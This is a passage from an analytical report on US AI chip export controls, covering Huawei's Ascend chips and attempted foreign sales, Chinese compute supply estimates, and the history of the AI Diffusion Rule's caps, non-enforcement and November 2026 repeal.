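Opponents of the controls often argue that scarcity forced DeepSeek's engineers to find cheaper ways to train. V3's final training run cost only about $5.6 million at rental prices, but that figure leaves out earlier experiments, staff and failed attempts. The H800s were also legal when Nvidia sold them, so V3 is better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule than of the effect of the stricter rule that replaced it. DeepSeek also published its methods, which American companies can apply to many times as many chips.

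Efficiency gains also weaken the controls over time. A fixed number of chips can do more each year, so a limit that once delayed a dangerous use eventually stops delaying it. This matters most for the military uses that BIS cited in 2022, because a weapons laboratory needs far fewer than a million chips and the Chinese state can give it priority. The controls are better suited to limiting how widely China can use AI than to denying it any particular application.

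OpenAI and Anthropic offer a different explanation for the narrow gap between American and Chinese models. They have accused Chinese companies of training on the answers of American models. To the extent that this is true, chip controls cannot stop companies from collecting those answers, because doing so requires accounts rather than advanced chips.

The other main objection is that the controls strengthened Nvidia's competitors. Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China in 2025, at least on paper, and Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the H20 restrictions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) concludes that the H200 came too late because domestic chips already dominated the market.

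China's response when Washington relaxed the controls counts against Huang's argument that selling it chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Beijing stopped them from becoming dependent again by limiting purchases and keeping most of the chips out of the mainland, and said it was doing so for the sake of its own chipmakers. Selling more would have given China more compute without necessarily slowing Huawei down. Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing might have been less determined in 2026 if Washington had never cut it off in 2022, which is possible but can't be tested.

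By the end of 2025, Chinese companies were buying more from Huawei than from Nvidia, but their share of the world's compute was still shrinking. This suggests that domestic production had replaced some of the chips China could no longer buy but had not grown fast enough to keep up with the rest of the world.

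## Huawei: the main seller outside American control

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, sells its Ascend AI chips without asking the US government for licences. That makes it the obvious supplier for a country that can't get US approval. But public reports up to December 2026 show no confirmed sale of Ascends to a data centre outside China, and Epoch AI counts every Ascend as Chinese-owned because it lacks evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

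### One Ascend chip compared with one Nvidia chip

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026. It has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads from it at 1.6 trillion bytes a second, half as fast as the 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, the stage of inference that depends mostly on arithmetic. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has 144 gigabytes and reads 4 trillion bytes a second, so it is better suited to generating answers.

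Both versions do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The 910C counts as nearly 0.8 of an H100, so by this measure the new chip is slower than the one it replaces. It is probably slower because its pieces of silicon are smaller. The 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces to about 400 square millimetres so that fewer would be faulty.

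The table compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, mostly using Epoch AI's figures. Both prices are rough, and the Ascend price is an assumption.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 |
| Memory speed (trillion bytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 4-bit operations per second per dollar (trillions) | 0.10 | 0.34 |
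| Memory speed per dollar (gigabytes a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At these prices, Huawei's chips might be fair value for a buyer that mainly wants to run a finished model, because that work depends heavily on memory speed. Training a model on them would cost much more than on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia is also pulling ahead. Its Rubin chips, which reached their first customers in autumn 2026, read 22 trillion bytes a second from memory. Epoch AI expects the gap in arithmetic performance to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei plans to sell the Ascend 960 that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, will probably be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024.

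### Large systems built from weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix did about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the Nvidia rack and had over three times as much memory. But it drew about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the Nvidia rack. A country with a fixed power supply would therefore get less than half as much arithmetic from CloudMatrix systems as from Blackwell racks.

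The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and links up to 8,192 chips. Its peak computing power is about 4,100 H100-equivalents, the same as 25 Blackwell racks. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot do that with thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod, and eight pods to a system. Chips in the same rack exchange data quickly, but data moving between distant chips shares links that may be congested.

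This layout works best when programmers can keep most of the traffic local. It may suit mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into many parts and use only a few for each token. Huawei has not published how fast data moves between distant parts of the system, so its performance on other work is hard to judge.

Software is the bigger worry for a foreign buyer. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, came out in 2018 and is still years behind CUDA. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. A ministry with a small team is unlikely to do better, though running a popular open-weight model is much easier than training a new one.

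Huawei's software could improve quickly. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have good reason to find and fix faults that waste computing time. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and is adapting Ascend chips to work with PyTorch. The Ascend 950 also has hardware support for CUDA's style of programming, which should make Nvidia code easier to convert.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

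Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, according to The Decoder, and Bernstein estimated about 700,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, which Epoch AI suspects may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number of chips. Huawei's targets warrant some caution because, according to IEEE ComSoc, its earlier projections for 2026 included silicon it already had in stock and its own guesses about yields.

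Huawei's chip revenue should rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026). That 60% increase is close to the 66% increase in compute that Epoch AI estimates.

Nvidia will probably ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range of estimates.

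Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make |
| 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled before the US controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

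The smuggling figures are speculative, but the table shows how much Huawei still relied on foreign components. The 910Cs alone account for about 40% of the year's compute, and they use foreign HBM that Huawei cannot legally replace.

### Yields, foreign stocks and memory

SMIC does not have ASML's EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

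Yields are worse too, especially for large chips, which are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same density of defects. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of pieces of silicon the size of those in the 910C would work, compared with 35% of pieces the size of those in the 950.

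At a 35% yield, a wafer would provide enough silicon for about 25 Ascend 950s, so a million chips a year would take roughly 3,300 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own plants. Poor yields make Ascends more expensive, but SMIC could still make several times as many processors as Huawei needs.

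SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Huawei therefore has to guess well in advance what its customers will need.

Until recently, Huawei could also use processors made in Taiwan. It bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite the US controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei built up a stock of 2.9 million dies, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. In September 2025, it expected the stock to run out within nine months.

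High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Smugglers can supply some more, but TrendForce reports that HBM on the grey market typically costs several times the normal price.

That leaves CXMT, China's largest memory maker. At the end of 2025 it was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's HBM is about two generations behind the best, and Huawei has to share it with other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

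The other Chinese vendors depend on the same suppliers as Huawei. Cambricon, the best known, sold about 110,000 of its main chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, up from 25,000 the year before. Each counts as about a quarter of an H100, so the total was below 30,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that it would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and find enough HBM. Baidu, Alibaba and Biren are also increasing production of their own chips. Foreign buyers would face the same shortages with any of these vendors.

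### The American warning about using Ascends

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule and published guidance on Ascend chips. In its first press release, BIS stated that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon softened this to a warning about the risks, but kept the legal argument.

US law forbids dealing in a product when you know that somebody broke export rules to make or deliver it. BIS presumes that advanced Chinese AI chips involve such a violation, because their makers probably used American technology or equipment without the necessary licence. Anyone who buys, finances, transports or uses one could therefore be breaking US law too. BIS's guidance named the 910B, 910C and an unreleased 910D. The same reasoning appears to cover the 950, whose TPP of about 8,000 is well above the 4,800 at which the strictest US controls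 begin.

Penalties can include fines, prison and the loss of access to American goods. Losing that access is the most serious threat to a foreign government or telecoms company, which probably wants Nvidia chips as well. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, so a company with business in both countries could face penalties whichever government it obeyed.

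The guidance interprets existing law. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that it still stood as a warning to buyers in September 2026 and that no government had openly defied it. Nobody knows whether the United States would punish a friendly government for using a few thousand chips.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

| Date | Place | What was on offer | Position in December 2026 |
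|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend chips | Minister's office withdrew the announcement |
| July 2025 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | A few thousand older 910Bs | No known sale |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Possible use of Ascends | No known deployment |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips | No confirmed Huawei contract |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910Cs for a national AI project | Government planning an American and a Chinese system |

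Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, made the first announcement less than a week after the US guidance, saying that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The trade ministry described the project as a private initiative that the government had not endorsed. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Huawei offered too few chips in the Gulf and Thailand for a large data centre to rely on. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it also offered customers remote access to CloudMatrix systems in China, which would have let it earn foreign revenue without exporting scarce hardware. By August 2026, more than a year of such efforts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia had failed, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). Huawei was only considering deploying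 its Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

Huawei offered to build government data centres in Egypt within 12 months, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). The bid included 1,408 Ascend 950s for training and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for inference. The whole order would provide at most about as much computing power as 1,000 Nvidia H100s, or a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips.

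Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that the US State Department had begun putting together a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to rival Huawei's. Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September, and the two governments agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, still considers the Americans the winners. The outcome of the data centre tender is unclear.

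Malaysia's second attempt could become the first real sale. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that in September 2026 the government was seriously evaluating 910Cs for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under its own control. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg the government saw the choice as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*.

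In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, to ask for a role for American companies in Malaysia's AI project. In November the United States pledged $50 million to the project, according to bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site. By 9 December, Malaysia was preparing to build two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). The two systems are still only planned, and the number of Huawei Ascend chips involved, if any, is not public.

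Huawei's interest led to a competing American offer for Egypt and American money for Malaysia. A credible Huawei bid can improve a country's bargaining position in Washington even if Huawei never delivers a chip, but only if the United States wants to keep that country as a customer.

### Two forecasts about foreign markets

Critics of US export controls, including Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, argue that restrictions hand markets to Huawei. A country that can't get Nvidia chips, or is tired of waiting for a licence, buys Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Once its engineers have learned Huawei's CANN software and its data centres have adopted Huawei's networking, it has good reason to order from Huawei again.

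The usual precedent is Huawei's rise in telecoms. Pixel Magazine notes that the company went from an almost unknown supplier to the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and argues that the Egyptian contract is valuable for the example it would set. A working data centre in Cairo would promote Huawei's chips better than anything the company could publish about them.

The two leading cases are not clear evidence for this argument, because neither country was simply shut out of the American market. The United States offered Egypt chips, and Malaysia began evaluating Huawei's Ascend chips two months before the November 2026 rule tightened its access to American ones. Malaysia said its aim was to control its data, and it might want a second supplier regardless of the export rules.

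The opposing forecast is that Chinese customers will buy nearly everything Huawei makes for years. They clearly want more chips than Huawei can supply. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Few arrived, but all the approved chips together could have provided nearly as much compute as all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026, depending on the mix of models.

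The size of any surplus depends on how much compute Chinese companies can make or import and how much they want. Demand is hard to measure, so a cautious assumption is that they want to keep their share of the world's compute at about 5%, where it was at the end of 2025. The table gives the result in H100-equivalents.

| Year | Chinese supply | Demand at 5% | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
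| 2026 | 1.1 million | 1.65 million | Shortage of about 0.5 million |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1.5 million | 5 million | Shortage of about 3.5 million |
| 2030, optimistic | 12–18 million | 5 million | Surplus of 7–13 million |

The 2026 supply consists of 880,000 chips from Huawei, about 130,000 from Cambricon if it meets its target, and roughly 100,000 licensed Nvidia chips. Demand is estimated at 5% of the roughly 33 million chips that vendors may add worldwide that year. The 2028 supply includes one million chips from Huawei and about half a million from other Chinese vendors, assuming they use their share of CXMT's memory as efficiently as Huawei does. The 2028 demand estimate is probably too low because it is 5% of Nvidia's expected output alone, which leaves out other vendors.

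The last row uses an optimistic Epoch AI scenario in which Chinese factories use 18 times as many wafers for HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Nvidia's output stops growing after 2028. Even then, the surplus would disappear if Chinese companies wanted 12–18% of the compute instead of 5%. CXMT's HBM output and the number of chips that Chinese companies are still waiting for would therefore settle the argument. If CXMT misses its 2027 targets, large exports before 2030 are very unlikely.

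Huawei could export some chips even without a surplus. The Chinese government might accept longer waits for developers at home to gain customers abroad. Five percent of Huawei's 2026 output would be 75,000 chips, enough for 37 projects the size of Egypt's. Exports on that scale would make Huawei an option for small government data centres in many countries. But they would amount to only about 44,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what countries other than the United States and China are likely to add in the year. If the United States refused a country 100,000 H100-equivalents, replacing them would take more than a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output.

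## The AI Diffusion Rule: the 2025 plan to cap sales to most countries

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. BIS, the US export control office, never enforced the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026. Its limits still show how much compute American officials were willing to let countries buy when they didn't see them as threats but didn't fully trust them.

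### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, buyers in fewer than 50 countries needed a US licence for advanced AI chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), buyers in every country would need one for chips in the strictest performance category, which includes the H100. BIS made exceptions based on the country and the size of the order.

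The rule exempted companies based in the United States or 18 allies: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). These companies only had to certify how they would use the chips. The exemption depended on where the parent company had its headquarters, so the German subsidiary of a Polish company would not have qualified.

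At the other extreme, BIS kept its existing restrictions on the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Trade Compliance Resource Hub lists 24 of these countries.

That left about 150 countries in the middle, some of them close American partners. The group included Switzerland, Israel and the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece, as well as India, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states.

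BIS said it chose the 18 allies because their governments worked to stop chips from being diverted and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It is hard to tell from those criteria why Norway qualified and Switzerland did not.

The rule also split the European Union. Ten members were in the favoured group, 16 were in the middle group, and Cyprus was on the list of arms-embargoed countries. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a French company would have needed to check American law before sending a server to a Polish customer.

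Twenty-two countries in the middle group, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, already needed a licence. The rule would have helped them in one respect, because they would have known how many chips they could expect BIS to approve. It would only have restricted the other 130 or so, which could previously buy freely.

### What a country in the middle group could buy

The table converts the limits into H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

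| Route | Limit (million TPP) | H100s | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 | 1,700 | Each buyer, each year |
| Country allocation | 790 | 50,000 | Each country, 2025 to 2027 in total |
| Doubled allocation | 1,580 | 100,000 | Each country whose government gave security assurances |
| Approved operator, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | Each company in each country |
| Approved operator, late 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | Each company in each country |
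| Approved operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | Each company in each country |

Small orders needed no licence and did not use up the country's allocation. At $25,000 a chip, a university could have spent about $42 million a year this way. But the chips had to come directly from the exporter. A buyer that normally bought its servers from a local distributor would have had to find another seller or apply for a licence.

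For larger purchases, BIS would presume approval until the country reached 790 million TPP and refuse applications after that. The limit applied to the chips a country had at any one time, so a chip that broke or was resold abroad would make room for another. Each application needed a firm purchase order, and licences normally lasted a year, so a government could not easily reserve part of the allocation for a project it had not yet funded. A private data centre might have used the whole allocation first.

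The rule set the same allocation for every capped country regardless of population, so Luxembourg could have had one H100 for every 14 people and India one for every 29,000.

BIS could as much as double a country's allocation if the country's government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests. A licence applicant could start this process by naming officials in its own government for BIS to negotiate with.

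The largest limits were for national validated end users, BIS's term for data centre operators that passed a security review. Several could operate in the same country, each with its own limit, and none of their chips counted towards the country's allocation. Three of them in Poland could together have owned 960,000 H100s in 2027, on top of Poland's allocation of 50,000. The country allocation therefore capped only the chips held by companies that BIS had not vetted.

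BIS set the limits for approved operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The limits were to triple in the first year and grow another 2.7-fold in the second. Epoch AI found that the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the limits would have grown, so approved operators would probably have fallen a little further behind than BIS intended.

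American and allied companies could apply for a different authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. They could put up to 7% of their AI compute in any one country in the middle group and up to 25% in the whole group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 7% would have been about 350,000, seven times the basic national allocation.

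A country could thus have hosted plenty of compute as long as an American company owned it. The country's own cloud companies would have started at a disadvantage, because they would have had to share the national allocation or pass a review that American hyperscalers needed to pass only once for all countries.

The rule also limited renting as a way around the caps. A company in an allied country that bought chips under the exemption had to promise not to rent a customer from outside the group enough of them to train a model above the rule's threshold. BIS placed no new restrictions on paying for a model's answers.

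### What 50,000 H100s can do

Suppose Poland had put its whole allocation into one cluster and used it to train a single model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 16-bit precision, an H100 does up to 989 trillion operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that.

Operations = 50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^26

Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art. Poland's cluster could have done 10^26 operations in about 58 days. BIS intended the allocation to let countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier", but by this measure it was also enough to train some models at the frontier.

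But a developer also needs chips for experiments, large runs that fail and serving its users. If Poland had used half its chips to serve users and a quarter for experiments, the remaining 12,500 would have taken almost eight months to do 10^26 operations. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so by the time the run finished, Poland might have been able to download a better model than the one it had trained.

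Know-how matters at least as much. Anthropic's operation counts depend on methods it has developed over years and does not fully publish, so a new team using the same number of operations would probably get a worse model. Anthropic has those methods and still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The cap would have restricted only the minority of middle-group countries that could afford to reach it, such as the Gulf states, the data centre hubs of Southeast Asia, India and perhaps a few ambitious European countries. In 2026 a buyer would more likely have ordered Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed about 22,000 B200s, or some 300 racks. Those racks would cost around $1 billion and need about 44 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Most countries in the middle group have never come close to spending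 that much on AI chips.

For that minority, the cap would have become tighter every year. The country allocation was fixed, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 and probably more than doubled in 2026. Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.75% of the world total at the end of 2024, 0.25% a year later and 0.1% by the end of 2026. BIS wanted companies to apply for approved status, and the fixed allocation would have given them a stronger reason to do so each year.

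### Efficiency gains and open-weight models

Better training methods weaken a cap over time, as they do the controls on China, so critics of hardware limits argue that capability will spread anyway. A company could have bought 1,700 H100s without a licence under the small-order exemption and used them to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about ten weeks.

How long a cap delays a capability depends on how far out of reach it is and how fast methods improve:

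Delay in years = log(R) ÷ log(g)

Here R is the compute needed for the capability today divided by the compute the country can use, and g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If the capability needs ten times the compute the country has, the delay is about two years if that requirement falls to a third of its level each year, and about 15 months if it falls to a sixth. A longer training run or smuggled chips would shorten the delay further.

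Defenders of caps reply that efficiency gains help everyone. A developer with 100 times as many chips still has 100 times as many after both have adopted a better method, and can use them to train a stronger model or try more ideas. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep American developers ahead, but a weak one if the aim is to stop anyone outside a small group from ever having a model that can, say, help design a biological weapon, because under the formula caps delay any fixed capability by only a finite time.

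BIS wanted to protect American leadership in AI, which it said was a matter of national security. It also wanted to limit the dangers of AI models, which it expected to make chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance easier. It argued that a delay was useful in itself because developers could study the risks of each generation of models and find safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world. Whether a delay of a year or two is worthwhile depends on how much safety work developers do in that time.

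Open-weight models are a bigger problem for caps because a country can get one without training anything. The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of model weights, the parameters a model learns in training, but BIS exempted weights that a developer had published. The agency knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open weights to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks.

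The weight controls covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally have refused to let anyone send such a model's weights to a company from the middle group. It exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open model, since nobody would have much reason to steal them.

By late 2026, those conditions would have left few models subject to the controls. Most of the year's new Claude models used too little compute to qualify. A model that did qualify would have been controlled only until an open-weight model caught up with it, which takes about four months at the current gap. BIS had called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available, but it would have needed one within two years.

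Chips still limit how widely a country can use a downloaded model. Llama 3.1 405B, at 16-bit precision, needs two servers of eight H100s each, so 50,000 H100s could run about 3,100 copies. Each copy can serve many people who ask occasional questions, but far fewer AI agents that work for hours on a task. If agents do a growing share of a country's office work, the number of copies the country can run will matter to its economy and armed forces. A chip cap limits that number, however good the free models are.

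Capping chip sales does almost nothing about a danger that requires only a few copies of a model. A criminal group could run an open-weight model on a couple of servers to help it break into computers, and the rule's small-order exemption allowed purchases many times that size.

Relying on open weights is also risky for the capped country, because the leading open-weight models come from a small number of Chinese developers, who could stop publishing them. Without enough chips, the country could not then train a replacement or even keep improving the last version.

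### Objections to the caps and the case for them

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as BIS published it, calling it overreach that would weaken American leadership by suppressing competition. Nvidia had an interest in selling without limits, but the caps might have cost it less than it feared. While chips were scarce, it could have sold to American buyers the chips it could not sell to capped countries such as Poland. The larger risk was to its future sales, since a country that expected to use up its allocation in 2026 had a reason to look for another supplier in 2025. Huawei had few chips to spare in those years, so that search would probably have failed at first.

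The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members differently from others. It argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. Poland's government protested against the country's place in the middle group.

These complaints were about status as well as supply. Few European countries outside the favoured list were about to buy 50,000 H100s, but a company planning a large data centre would have had one more reason to choose Germany over Poland, perhaps years before Poland reached its limit.

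BIS's main argument for covering the whole world was that chips sold to one country can end up in another. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not legally import. If only exports to some countries need licences, smugglers can switch to buying through a country that isn't covered. With a worldwide requirement, the US government would also have known who owned large numbers of chips and where they were.

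Later events support that argument. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026, BIS introduced licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. All five had been in the middle group. But while stopping diversion takes licences and inspections, it isn't obvious that a cap is needed too. BIS could have checked every large sale to Switzerland without capping the country in advance at 50,000 H100s.

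A better argument for the caps is that they let BIS offer more chips in exchange for better security. A government could double its allocation by protecting its chips, and a company could get several times the national allocation by securing its data centres. Without a cap, neither would have gained any chips by doing so.

The United States can also bargain with one country at a time. After the Trump administration dropped the rule, the law firm Jenner & Block suggested in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new restrictions could give Washington leverage in trade talks. The administration did negotiate with countries individually, most prominently with the Gulf states.

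Individual deals can be tailored to each country's risks, and they spare countries like Poland a limit they did nothing to deserve. But the Diffusion Rule would have given a small country with nothing to offer Washington the same published allocation as a rich one, while under individual deals Washington might not agree to negotiate with the small country at all. The rule's three-year schedule would also have helped businesses plan, if they trusted the government to keep to it.

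### Non-enforcement, a second worldwide plan and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS dropped the rule 48 hours before the deadline, calling its requirements "burdensome", according to the research firm Kharon. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to repeal it and issue a replacement "in the future". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

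For buyers in the middle group, the caps ended immediately in practice but not in law. BIS had only issued a press release, and the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. A company that shipped 60,000 H100s to Poland in that time was relying on the government's promise not to enforce its own regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

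Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. Agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. The Commerce Department argued that the press release was only the first step towards a repeal.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, accepted that argument for the planned repeal but not for the order to stop enforcing the rule. That order was final and applied to everyone, so GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit it to Congress. GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, but it cannot make an agency enforce a rule, and BIS did not start enforcing this one.

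By then the administration had drafted and abandoned its own worldwide plan. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) explains that this was the next stage of the Diffusion Rule's rulemaking under a new name. BIS had said it would repeal parts of the 2025 rule and introduce a "more streamlined framework".

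A week later, Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would require American permission for nearly all AI chip exports, to any country. Press reports said that purchases of up to 1,000 chips would get a fairly simple review, and that for purchases of more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have to make commitments to the United States.

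If the draft counted Blackwell chips, those steps were at about 2,300 and 460,000 H100-equivalents. The lower step was close to the Biden administration's small-order limit. The upper step was about nine times that administration's country allocation, and reaching it would have triggered negotiations instead of a refusal. The draft would still have given the US government a say over every large data centre in the world, including those in the 18 countries that the Biden administration had exempted.

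The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule on 13 March. An administration official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with BIS having submitted the draft as a final rule, usually the last stage before publication. The administration gave no reason for the withdrawal.

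On 19 November 2026, BIS finally repealed the country allocations, the special status of the 18 allies and the controls on model weights. BIS said in the notice that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The repeal was part of the new rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, but BIS did not mention the repeal in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

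BIS kept both the worldwide reach of US law over foreign-made chips and an exception for manufacturing. The exception lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive AI chips without a licence in order to develop, make or store them, but not to train models. Without it, a company assembling Nvidia servers in a country with a licence requirement would need a licence to receive the chips.

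The repeal left countries in the former middle group with very different levels of access. Companies in Switzerland and Poland can again buy American AI chips for their own use without a licence, in any quantity they can afford and obtain. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company could have expected approval until its country reached 50,000 H100s. It now needs a licence and has no published allocation to plan around.

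## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chips by agreement between governments

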